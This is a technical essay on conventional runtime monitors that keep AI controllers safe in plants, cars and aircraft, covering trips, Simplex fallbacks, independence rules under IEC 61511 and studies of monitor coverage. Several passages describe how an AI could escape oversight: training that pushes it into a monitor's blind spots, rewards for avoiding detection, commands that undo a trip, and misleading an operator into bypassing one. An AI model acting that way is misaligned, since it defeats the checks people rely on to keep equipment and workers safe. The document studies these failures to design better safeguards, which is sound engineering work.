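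Raising an alarm whenever two AI systems disagree can cause frequent interruptions. Doran and Reif's two digit classifiers disagreed on 0.46% of images. At that rate, a system reading ten images a second would raise an alarm about every 22 seconds. A designer can require the disagreement to last for several images, which filters out momentary errors but delays the response to real ones. The system can also respond less drastically than by stopping. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a car to drive slowly when its lidar detects nonexistent objects in fog, which would make a sudden stop less dangerous. Frequent slowing is tolerable on a road, but a reactor operator would not accept a shutdown every few hours.

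### Fewer demands on a protection system

A second AI system can also reduce how often a conventional protection system has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby take the idea from nuclear plants, which commonly have three layers. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system steers it back when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

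For a car, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a primary AI system, a different AI system dedicated to safety, and a conventionally engineered emergency brake. Suppose the primary system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an unidentified obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The AI safety system also detects an unidentified obstruction, but early enough to change lanes. The AI safety system needs to succeed often enough to make emergency braking rare, so modest confidence in it is sufficient. An operator can check whether it does by counting how often the brake activates in trials.

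Fewer demands on the brake reduce the accident rate in proportion only if the brake's pfd is the same for the demands that remain. Suppose the pfd is 0.001 and the primary system alone would call on the brake 100 times a year. The brake then fails about once in ten years. If a second AI system handles 90 of those demands and the pfd stays at 0.001 for the other ten, the brake fails about once in a hundred years. But the 90 may be easy cases that the brake would have handled anyway. Then all the failures are among the remaining ten, where the brake's pfd is 0.01, and it still fails about once in ten years. To claim the lower accident rate, the operator has to test the brake on the demands that get past both AI systems.

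## How does a non-AI monitor keep an AI controller safe?

Conventional safety monitors depend on having an easier task than the controller. A monitor only has to detect that a limit is threatened, while the controller has to find a good action among many. The emergency brake in Bloomfield and Rushby's car, for example, stops for any obstruction without having to identify it, which is much easier than choosing a lane.

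*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the point with sorting. An engineer has a slow sorting program (a bubble sort) that has been proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program may rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or change items. A checker then runs through the result once to see whether it is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. For a million items, good sorting programs need about 20 million comparisons, but checking the order takes only 999,999. The final list is always correct, although in a bad case the slow program needs about 500 billion comparisons to produce it.

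Control problems rarely have such a clear test. Whether a cooling valve should be 40% or 45% open depends on energy prices, wear and what happens next. Sha argues that a command of unknown correctness is still safe to carry out if the equipment will stay within its stability margin afterwards. The monitor rejects commands that might take the equipment outside that margin and allows all others, including mediocre ones.

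A non-AI monitor works only if engineers can state the safety limit and measure, without AI, how close the equipment is to it. A maximum temperature meets both conditions. A rule against hitting pedestrians is easy to state, but measuring the distance to a pedestrian may require AI.

### Limits on the AI's outputs

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit between the AI and the equipment. It replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. The AI stays in control, and its next command within the range passes through unchanged. The limit can be a few lines of conventional software or a physical constraint, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow.

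If every permitted command is safe in every state the equipment can reach, the AI cannot cause the hazard, and the assessor doesn't need a failure probability for the AI. That condition is strict. For example, running a heater at full power may be safe while coolant flows, and closing the coolant valve may be safe while the heater is off, but doing both at once is dangerous. Separate limits on the heater and the valve would allow that combination. Adelard therefore expects this argument to succeed only where the range of outputs is simple or physical constraints make the equipment harmless.

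A sequence of permitted commands can also be dangerous. One of Sha's examples of an unverifiable component is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. A limit of 1 mg per press does not prevent an overdose if the patient presses the button a hundred times. If the pump also ignores presses for ten minutes after each dose, the patient receives an average of at most 6 mg an hour. Enforcing this limit requires a clock and a memory, but it is still far simpler than judging how much pain relief the patient needs.

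Output limits are not enough to complete the safety case under British rules, which require the operator to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Adelard explains this by pointing out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe as the AI. The operator also has to show that using AI is preferable to using a conventional controller.

### A separate trip

A trip compares a reading from the equipment, such as temperature or pressure, with a fixed set point and shuts the equipment down when the reading reaches it, regardless of the AI's commands. It therefore also protects against dangers the AI did not cause, such as a broken pump. After a shutdown, a person normally finds the cause and resets the system before the AI resumes control.

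The set point has to allow for everything that can happen before the shutdown takes effect. Consider a vessel that heats up unless an AI controller supplies enough cooling. Its temperature must not exceed 350 °C, and it can rise by at most 2 °C per second, even with no cooling. The total response time is 5 seconds, which covers sensor delay, trip logic, valve movement and the time until the temperature stops rising. The sensor can be wrong by up to 3 °C in either direction.

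If the sensor reads low, the true temperature is already 3 °C above the set point when the trip starts to act. It then rises by up to another 10 °C. The highest safe set point is therefore

350 − (2 × 5) − 3 = 337 °C.

Suppose the AI saves energy by running the vessel at 340 °C, where it needs less cooling. The vessel is 10 °C below its 350 °C limit and nothing has failed, but the sensor reads somewhere between 337 and 343 °C, so the trip shuts the vessel down. If the operator raised the set point to 344 °C to avoid this shutdown, the temperature could reach 344 + 3 + 10 = 357 °C after a loss of cooling, which is above the limit.

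Sensor error reduces the usable range twice. The set point has to be 3 °C lower in case the sensor reads low, and the vessel has to run more than 3 °C below the set point in case the sensor reads high. With limit L, fastest rise r, response time t and sensor error e, the highest operating temperature that avoids false trips is just under

L − rt − 2e,

which is 334 °C for this vessel. To run at 340 °C, the operator has to improve the equipment. With the same sensor, the response time would have to be less than 2 seconds. With a sensor accurate to 1 °C, it could be almost 4 seconds.

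The operator could also slow the temperature rise to less than 0.8 °C per second. A mechanical stop that keeps the cooling valve partly open could limit how fast the AI can heat the vessel, but the temperature could still rise by 2 °C per second if the coolant pump failed. The operator can assume the slower rate only if the stop, or some other measure, limits heating from every cause.

This conflict is likely whenever the AI's task is to improve efficiency. If a hotter vessel is cheaper to run, an optimiser will tend to settle just below the trip point, where small disturbances cause shutdowns. Adelard describes the same trade-off more generally, saying that tighter bounds make an AI system easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using AI.

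### Switching to a fallback controller

A trip works only if the equipment has a safe state. An aircraft in flight does not, so something has to keep flying it after the monitor intervenes. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module reads the state of the equipment and estimates whether a complex controller's next command could take the equipment outside the region that a simpler, verified controller can handle. If so, the module switches to the simpler controller.

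Lui Sha and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex well before anyone proposed it for neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because an upgrade might stop production. Voting among three computers made upgrades no easier, because the other two would outvote a single upgraded computer, while two upgraded computers with the same bug would outvote the third. With Simplex, engineers could replace software while the plant was running, and a trusted safety controller could take over if the new version misbehaved. In a demonstration, audience members inserted arbitrary bugs into a program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the bugs could not make the control worse.

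Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an in-service example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years by 2008. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the region where the older laws can keep it stable.

Few AI components have such a predecessor. Adelard thinks a conventional system is unlikely to provide redundancy for an AI component, and expects most handovers to go to a person. This is probably right if the backup has to perform the AI's whole task, but a fallback can do much less. Conventional software may not be able to drive a car across a city, but a program that brakes smoothly to a halt in its lane is easier to build. The hard part is then showing that stopping there is safe.

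*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces how the idea became an aviation standard. Sha presented it in an aerospace context in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it "run time assurance". The first edition of ASTM's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still meant mainly for unmanned aircraft but says that parts of it may apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems.

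The standard's design has four conventional parts around the unverified function:

- An input manager checks that data are in range and consistent with each other before the other parts use them.
- A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, the output of the unverified function, or both with a trigger threshold.
- A switch connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft.
- One or more recovery functions supply commands when the monitor selects them.

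The trigger threshold lies inside outer bounds, just as the vessel's set point of 337 °C lies inside its limit of 350 °C. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, a recovery function takes over. It may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, after which the monitor can return control to the AI, or it may only be able to hold the aircraft safely between the threshold and the outer bounds. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the arrangement has failed.

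ASTM's main example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, where the unverified function is the human pilot. The system leaves the pilot in control until a crash into the ground is imminent, then has an autopilot fly a recovery manoeuvre. It returns control when the aircraft is no longer heading towards nearby terrain. Disorientation and loss of consciousness are hard to predict, but the system doesn't have to diagnose them because it responds to the aircraft's path. The same principle would apply if an AI replaced the human pilot.

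Suddenly returning control to the AI can jolt the equipment, because many controllers keep an internal record of past errors that becomes outdated while another controller is in charge. Sha and colleagues solved this problem for software upgrades by giving the new controller live data and ignoring its output until it settled. A monitor can do the same before handing control back to an AI.

The original fault may remain after the output settles. A fixed model repeats its mistakes, so returning control to it under the same conditions may immediately trigger another intervention. Automatic return is reasonable if the cause was a passing disturbance, such as a gust of wind. After repeated interventions, it makes more sense to keep the fallback in control until an engineer has found the cause.

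### States from which the fallback can recover

The vessel's set point is a simple case of a more general rule: the monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed. Let R be a set of states, none of which breaks the safety limit, such that the fallback can keep the equipment in R from any state in R. If x is the current state, a the AI's proposed action and w a disturbance, the equipment moves to a next state f(x, a, w). The monitor applies this rule:

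use a if f(x, a, w) is in R for every disturbance w that the design allows for; otherwise use the fallback's action.

If the equipment starts in R, it stays in R. The monitor accepts an AI action only if the next state will be in R. Otherwise the fallback acts, which keeps the equipment in R by the definition of R. *Synergistic Simplex* uses a set of this kind in its safety proof.

The argument holds for any AI, however badly it behaves. This is a large advantage over failure-free testing, which must start again whenever the model is retrained. One benefit of the design that ASTM lists is that the unverified function can be upgraded after certification with few changes to the approval. A retrained model may trigger the fallback more often, which affects the overall failure rate, but the proof that the fallback can recover stays valid.

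The proof depends on the model of the equipment, the range of disturbances and the accuracy of the sensors. If a coolant pipe is partly blocked, the vessel may heat faster than 2 °C per second, making some previously recoverable states unrecoverable. The monitor will keep using the old set of recoverable states unless someone detects the blockage.

A shutdown can recover the vessel from any true temperature up to 340 °C, because the temperature rises by at most 10 °C before the shutdown takes effect. The energy-saving AI was therefore operating exactly at the edge of the recoverable set, with no allowance for sensor error.

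A monitor that measures the rate of heating as well as the temperature can sometimes allow a wider operating range. Suppose the vessel's rate of heating can increase by at most 0.2 °C per second every second, rather than jumping straight to 2 °C per second. If the temperature is steady when cooling fails, it rises by at most ½ × 0.2 × 5² = 2.5 °C in 5 seconds. The set point can then be 350 − 3 − 2.5 = 344.5 °C, and running at 340 °C causes no false trips. If the temperature is already rising at 1 °C per second, the vessel could heat by 7.5 °C, and the set point has to drop to 339.5 °C. The recoverable set now depends on both the temperature and its rate of change. To allow the wider range, the monitor has to measure the rate reliably, and the safety case has to justify the figure of 0.2.

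For equipment with many interacting variables, engineers often find a recoverable set with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that never increases while a given controller is running. If the function is below some threshold when the fallback takes over, it stays below that threshold, so all states below it are recoverable, provided none of them breaks the safety limit. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note that a Lyapunov function is not easy to find for a controller that uses learning. A design that needs one for the AI as well as the fallback therefore loses much of the simplicity that made Simplex attractive.

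The choice of fallback also affects how much freedom the AI has. *Synergistic Simplex* criticises an earlier design for cars whose only fallback was a full stop, because it could be too cautious even when the AI had made no mistake. In the paper's own design, the monitor first sends the violated limits back to the AI, which then proposes a new action. If that action also fails the check, the fallback takes over. The second attempt uses some of the response time, so if it took one second in the vessel example, the set point would have to drop by 2 °C.

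### What the monitor observes

Output limits, trips and Simplex all monitor what the AI does or what happens to the equipment. Adelard calls these behaviour monitors and distinguishes them from environment monitors, which check whether the AI is working in the conditions it was designed for, and health monitors, which check for signs of trouble inside the AI.

Engineers can build a behaviour monitor without AI whenever conventional sensors can measure the hazard. An environment monitor can also work without AI if the permitted conditions are defined by simple measurements, such as position, wind speed or time of day. Checking whether an image has suitable lighting is harder. Adelard suggests narrowing the permitted conditions to ones that a monitor can check, or changing the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and monitoring the light level. Health monitors nearly always depend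 on the AI itself. Many use the network's own confidence score, and Adelard warns against treating this score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The first used a fixed rule to check whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content with the range found in the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. Only the first used no training data, although the second needed that data only to set its limits and then ran on ordinary arithmetic.

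The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 simulated images by a strict measure of accuracy. The published results allow a comparison between the share of all images that each monitor rejected and the share of the network's errors among them:

| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of the network's errors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
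| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns. The first two monitors were hardly better than random at finding errors, while the monitor inside the network was almost twice as good. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three accepted. The position monitor also had a separate purpose, since there is reason to intervene when an aircraft is outside the permitted approach, even if the network has found the runway.

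Dario and colleagues also tested damaged images. When they added slight noise, the image-property monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them. The monitor was good at detecting unfamiliar images but poor at detecting the network's mistakes. These results give assessors a reason to prefer behaviour monitors wherever the hazard is measurable, because a limit on the equipment's state applies to every kind of AI error, including errors on ordinary inputs.

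### False trips, repeated switching and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor also adds hazards. The most common is a false trip, an intervention when nothing is wrong. If the vessel's trip takes ten readings a second, it takes about 315 million a year. Even if only one reading in 100 million is falsely high, the vessel will shut down unnecessarily about three times a year. Each shutdown interrupts production, and cooling and restarting the vessel may carry risks too. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore an AI sensor that produces many false alarms. They might also be tempted to bypass an oversensitive trip.

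Requiring three high readings in a row would filter out nearly all isolated errors, but it delays a real trip by 0.2 seconds. The temperature can rise by 0.4 °C in that time, so the set point has to drop from 337 to 336.6 °C. This rule would not help if the sensor stuck at a high value. ASTM recommends that the designer choose a trigger threshold that keeps false alarms within an acceptable rate, and that the specification for the whole aircraft state this rate.

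Simplex can also switch back and forth rapidly between the AI and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a fallback controller takes over the vessel at 337 °C and hands back control as soon as the reading drops to 336.9 °C. If the AI's target is still 340 °C, the temperature will soon reach 337 °C again. The repeated switching wears out the valves and may disturb other parts of the plant. The usual remedy is a gap between the two thresholds, for example taking over at 337 °C and returning control only after the reading has stayed below 325 °C for ten minutes. A wide gap keeps the AI out of use for longer but gives the operators time to look for the cause.

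The most serious hazard is a fallback that is unsafe in the state where it takes over. A sudden stop may be safe for a car on an empty street but dangerous on a level crossing. Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the reactor is safe only if cooling continues. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo drones in which the monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. This fallback relies on the drone coming down on unpopulated land, so the boundary must be further from the nearest houses than the drone can travel after the monitor acts. The vessel's set point is calculated in the same way.

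Designers can provide several fallbacks for different states, but the monitor then needs a rule for choosing between them, and that rule can be wrong too. ASTM requires a priority scheme and suggests choosing the available recovery function with the lowest risk. The available fallbacks can change during operation. A car that plans to stop on the hard shoulder cannot do so in a tunnel without one, and a backup controller may have failed unnoticed since its last test.

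Nagarajan and colleagues describe how to look for gaps at the design stage. For each intended operating point of the AI, the designer checks that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation at that point. In the vessel example, running at 340 °C fails this check with the existing trip and sensor, so the operator must improve the equipment or keep the AI below 334 °C.

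## What makes the monitor independent of the AI?

A monitor that contains no AI can still fail at the same time as the AI. Suppose the AI controller and the trip both read the heated vessel's only temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks at 320 °C, the AI gets no sign that the vessel needs more cooling, and the trip, even if it is a plain relay that has passed every test, stays inactive however hot the vessel becomes.

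Under the first edition of IEC 61511, the standard that applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants, independence is adequate when neither the failure of a non-safety function nor reprogramming access to that function's software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function (IEC, 2003). Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that a protective system should be able to act without relying on the control system or on common supplies. Both definitions concern whether the monitor still works when the AI misbehaves. They don't cover whether a working monitor can cope with the particular hazards that the AI creates, which can change whenever developers retrain it.

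### Shared sensors and a shared local model

Suppose a temperature sensor sticks at a low reading once in 100 years, and the rest of the trip has a pfd of 0.01. If the AI and the trip have separate sensors, a stuck sensor on the AI's side causes an accident only when the trip also fails, or once in 10,000 years on average. If they share a sensor, every such failure causes an accident, so the rate rises to once in 100 years, and fitting the trip with a better relay does not reduce it.

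IEC 61511 therefore bars a device from doing both jobs if its failure would create a demand on the safety function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. A second sensor of the same type may not be enough. HSE mentions level gauges that infer a liquid's depth from the pressure needed to push gas into it. These gauges misread when a temperature change alters the liquid's density, so one gauge for the AI and another for the trip would both be wrong at the same time.

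In a car, the monitor and the AI often share the local model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. The monitor may correctly calculate the stopping distance to every object in that model, but it will not brake for a pedestrian the AI left out.

To rule out this link, engineers can trace each of the monitor's inputs back to a physical sensor and confirm that no AI processes the signal on the way. They can then falsify the AI's inputs one by one and check that the monitor's readings stay the same. HSE also suggests comparing the protective system's reading with the control system's during operation. A persistent difference shows that one sensor is faulty, but the comparison can't reveal an error that both sensors share.

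### Shared computers, power and networks

Suppose the AI and the trip logic run on one computer, and an unusually large calculation by the AI delays the trip logic by 4 seconds. The set point of 337 °C allowed 5 seconds for the whole response, which can now take 9 seconds. The temperature can then reach 337 + 3 + 18 = 358 °C, above the 350 °C limit, even though the trip's own code is correct.

Under IEC 61511, hardware and software that can harm a safety function count as part of the safety system and must meet its safety integrity level (SIL). An operator who runs the AI on the trip's computer therefore has to show either that the AI meets the trip's SIL or that it cannot harm the trip, which is usually harder than justifying a separate computer.

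The effect of a power cut depends on the kind of action the monitor takes. If an electric current holds a fuel valve open against a spring, losing power closes the valve and shuts the plant down. But if the monitor has to start an emergency cooling pump, a single power cut can stop the AI, the monitor and the pump together. HSE treats the power supply in such cases as part of the protective system and recommends reserve supplies whose capacity the operator has tested. It also advises against running independent systems through the same multicore cable.

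A shared network creates a similar problem if the AI's traffic delays the trip signal. Sending the signal over a dedicated wire avoids this. The evidence for all of these links comes from deliberately overloading the AI's computer and network, cutting each supply in turn, and timing the monitor's full response.

### A shared mistake in the requirements

Suppose the plant changes its feedstock, and the new mixture starts to decompose at 320 °C. Engineers derived both the AI's training objective and the trip's set point from the 350 °C limit, and nobody updates it. The vessel then bursts even though the AI and the trip work as specified, and separate sensors, computers and power supplies would not prevent this.

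An author who writes both a controller and its checks also carries oversights from one to the other. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI coding agents wrote programs that play the video game Seaquest. Of the 111 failures the study classes as blind, the checks the agents had built into their own programs missed 59%, monitors they wrote on request missed 30%, and a general monitor missed 3%. A video game is very different from a chemical plant, but the result is a warning to operators who have one coding agent write both the control software and a supposedly independent conventional monitor.

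Testing the monitor against its specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification. The best evidence that the specification is right is a second hazard analysis by people who start from the physical process and have not seen the first. IEC 61511 requires a limited form of this independence, in that the assessment team must include at least one senior person from outside the design team. It also requires operators to compare the actual rate of demands with the rate assumed in the analysis. A trip that acts five times a year when the analysis predicted one demand in ten years suggests that someone has misunderstood the process.

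### Settings, timing and overrides

Engineers sometimes let the AI supply a value that the monitor uses in its calculations. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake on dry asphalt and almost 100 metres on ice. If the AI judges the road surface from a camera and the monitor relies on that judgement, one mistake can make the monitor brake more than 80 metres too late. In a plant, the AI might select the operating mode, and selecting start-up mode might disable some of the trips.

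A simple remedy is to let the AI make the monitor stricter but never more lenient. For example, the vessel's trip could use the lower of 337 °C and the AI's proposed set point. The worst the AI could then do through this link is cause false trips. To support the claim of independence, engineers list everything that can write to the monitor's settings and keep the fixed limits in memory that the AI's computer cannot change.

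*Synergistic Simplex* lets its conventional safety layer use the AI's lane detection, which earlier designs of this kind prohibited. The paper represents the software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread. Lane detection counts as independent of the AI's obstacle detection if no path of arrows leads from either to the other. But the two can meet this condition while using the same camera image, so glare could make both fail at once. An assessor would therefore also want data on how often they fail together.

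The AI also affects how much time the monitor has to act. Suppose an upgrade gives the AI control of a second heater, so the vessel can heat up at 4 °C per second. The trip set point then has to drop from 337 to 327 °C. If nobody changes it, the temperature can reach 360 °C even though the trip works as well as before.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports such a case with a robot arm under AI control. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The monitor gathers evidence over several steps before it raises an alarm, and in some runs the arm left the area within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence. The monitor was itself partly learned, but a conventional one that waits for several readings has the same weakness. The relevant test compares the monitor's full response time with the fastest change the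 AI can command.

Finally, the AI may be able to undo the monitor's action. If both send commands to the same fuel valve, the trip may close it and the AI's next command may reopen it a tenth of a second later. A second valve in series, which only the trip can operate, prevents this. HSE considers it normally practicable for a trip signal to act directly on the final switch. IEC 61511 requires the safety system to hold the plant in its safe state until someone resets it, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. Engineers can test whether the AI can override a trip by having its computer demand full heat throughout one.

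An AI assistant could also cause an override indirectly, by wrongly telling an operator that the trip's sensor is faulty. The operator might then bypass the trip. HSE expects operators to authorise, record and review every override. An assessor should ask what information the person authorising an override relies on, and whether any of it comes from the AI.

### Maintenance and updates

Suppose a technician calibrates the AI's sensor and the trip's sensor against the same faulty reference, so that both read 12 °C low. The vessel can then reach 337 + 12 + 3 + 10 = 362 °C, and comparing the two sensors does not reveal the error because they agree. A software release that contains both the AI's new version and the monitor's configuration file carries the same risk.

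HSE lists maintenance procedures and staff among the things that protective and control systems may share. It calls for calibration equipment traceable to national standards and a proof test after maintenance. Operators can also use different people and reference instruments for each system and leave some time between maintaining one and the other. These measures make a shared mistake less likely but do not rule it out. A proof test of the monitor after every update to the AI is cheap by comparison and would reveal many of the remaining mistakes.

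### Training with the monitor in place

Developers often train AI controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and receives a numerical reward. If a monitor blocks dangerous actions during training, the training data won't include their consequences, and the controller may not learn to avoid them.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tested whether agents come to depend on a monitor by training them with one and then removing it. In a simulated two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, agents succeeded in 92% of attempts with the monitor and 34% without it. With a small reward penalty for each intervention by the monitor, they succeeded in 73% with it and 46% without it. In a three-dimensional version with the same penalty, agents did equally well without the monitor, and agents that balanced a pendulum never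 came to depend on it. Whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed of its training run, so an assessor cannot predict dependence from the training method alone.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar effect in the video game Snake. When tested without a monitor, agents trained without one did better than agents trained with one, even those that had lost 100 points for each blocked action. By contrast, agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) kept much of their better behaviour after the experimenters removed the monitor, especially when they did so gradually. Rewards in that experiment were rare, and the monitor had kept agents safe long enough to find them. The results are compatible, since a monitor can both help an AI learn its task and leave it ignorant of some dangers.

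If the AI comes to depend on the monitor, the monitor has to act more often, which matters even if nobody intends to remove it. In one experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor intervened on 80.6% of the steps in a pendulum task, so the fallback controlled the pendulum most of the time. A monitor with a pfd of 0.001 that has to act a thousand times a year will fail about once a year, assuming the pfd stays the same. HSE counts a safety function that acts more than once a year as operating in high-demand mode, where a failure rate per hour replaces the pfd. An operator can detect the increase in demand by counting interventions.

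Training can also push the AI into the monitor's blind spots. If the AI loses reward only when the trip acts, and the trip's sensor sits near the coolant inlet, training will favour saving energy by letting the far end of the vessel overheat. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a visual reward raised both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

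Penalising interventions makes the AI less dependent on the monitor but also rewards it for avoiding detection. In a simulator, developers can instead penalise actual violations of the safety limit, whether or not the monitor detects them. The *Ablation Study* found that agents trained this way, without a monitor, were consistently among the best. For a vessel, the simulator would need to model the temperature at the far end as well as at the sensor.

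### Retraining and the failures that remain

Even an AI that never trained with the monitor can become harder to monitor as it improves. The monitor's coverage (the fraction of dangerous AI failures it detects and corrects in time) falls if most of the failures that developers remove are ones the monitor would have caught.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a conventional program used lidar, a sensor the network did not use, to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed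 the crashes with the monitor able to brake only in the last 2 seconds before impact, and counted how many it prevented. Under this method, false alarms could not cause crashes, so the monitor could not increase the number of crashes.

Versions 2 and 5 had the lowest crash rates without the monitor. The table gives crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | Without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | With monitor, version 2 → 5 |
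|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the network became safer but the car as a whole became less safe. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 alone crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. An assessor who measured coverage on version 2 and assumed it still applied to version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, compared with the actual figure of 0.174.

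If further training had only removed failures that the monitor would have caught, coverage would have dropped but the accident rate would have stayed the same. The accident rate rose, so version 5 must also have caused more crashes that the monitor could not prevent. The smallest differences in the table could be due to chance, and the results come from a single network that still crashed every two or three kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the results as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. They conclude that developers have to test the AI and the monitor together after every change to the AI.

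Guan and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. The monitor was an AI model judging camera images, so the experiment shows how retraining shifts failures but provides little evidence about conventional monitors. Training raised the robot's success rate from 67% to 97%. In one type of failure, a "hover", the robot keeps holding the cube above the tray floor. The monitor wrongly accepted 31% of hovers before training and 50% afterwards, but hovers became so rare that wrongly accepted ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. The monitor accepted a larger share of hovers after training because more of them were below the tray's rim, where the camera could not show the gap under the cube. The robot had not learned to fool the monitor, because only the simulator's true results determined which attempts it learned from.

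How far an assessor should worry depends on why the monitor fails. If a trip fails mainly because its valve sometimes sticks, it fails about equally often whatever the AI did to cause the demand, and retraining makes little difference. The monitor in the driving experiment missed obstacles or braked too late, which depends strongly on the situation. Overall coverage is an average over the different kinds of AI failure,

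coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …,

where each w is the share of dangerous failures of one kind and each c is the monitor's coverage of that kind. Retraining changes the shares. The average can never be lower than the smallest c, so an assessor who claims only that figure does not need to know the shares.

This works only if the monitor performs about equally well on all failures of one kind, and if retraining introduces no new kinds. The first condition failed for hovers, which had looked like a single kind of failure. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim but 148 of 160 below it. An assessor therefore needs test cases close to the physical boundary between safe and unsafe states, where small differences can hide a failure. Repeating these tests after each retraining keeps the coverage figure up to date.

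### Separation rules in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

Both standards let an operator use a control system that does not meet safety standards, as long as the operator claims little reliability for it in the safety case. Omron's *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system* reproduces IEC's summary of the conditions in IEC 61508. The operator must assume that the control system has more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and show that the actual rate is no higher than assumed. The operator must also identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep the control system separate and independent from every safety-related system.

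IEC 61511 similarly prohibits assuming that the control system's dangerous failure rate is better than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure every 11 years. If the control system also serves as a layer of protection, for instance by reducing the heat when the temperature gets high, the operator may only claim that it reduces the risk by less than a factor of ten. To claim more, the operator has to build the control system to the standard. HSE gives the same two limits, 10⁻⁵ per hour and 0.1 per demand. It recommends treating a control-system failure as part of how an accident starts and giving the control system no credit for risk reduction.

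These figures come from the 2003 edition of IEC 61511. BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of the 2016 edition. The consultancy Kenexis says the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour still applies and describes the factor of ten as a current ceiling. It also mentions a limit of two items per accident scenario when analysts take credit for the control system.

The limits cap the credit an AI controller can receive. If developers have not built the AI to the safety standards, an operator cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, however good the test results. Even that rate needs supporting evidence. Failure-free operation alone would have to last about 460,000 hours, or 53 years for one plant, to support it at 99% confidence. An operator without such evidence has to assume a higher rate and design the trip for more frequent demands.

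IEC 61511 treats separation partly as a matter of degree. The control and safety systems may exchange operating information as long as this does not compromise the safety function. Common-cause failures between them must be "sufficiently low" compared with the reliability the protection needs, and the assessment may be qualitative.

Even a small share of common causes can make a trip much less reliable. Suppose a trip has a pfd of 0.001, and 1% of the AI's dangerous failures come from a cause that also disables the trip. The trip then fails on about 1.1% of the demands that the AI creates, eleven times its nominal rate. To keep shared causes from adding more than a tenth to that nominal rate, they must account for fewer than one in 10,000 of the AI's dangerous failures. Operating records are unlikely to show this directly, so the assessor has to rely on removing the shared causes one by one.

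### Arguing non-interference

A non-interference argument is meant to show that nothing the AI does can stop the monitor from working. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) calls for a "tangible argument for non-interference" when an operator claims that an AI system has no impact on safety functions. Such an argument covers every possible behaviour of the AI, as does the proof that the fallback can recover.

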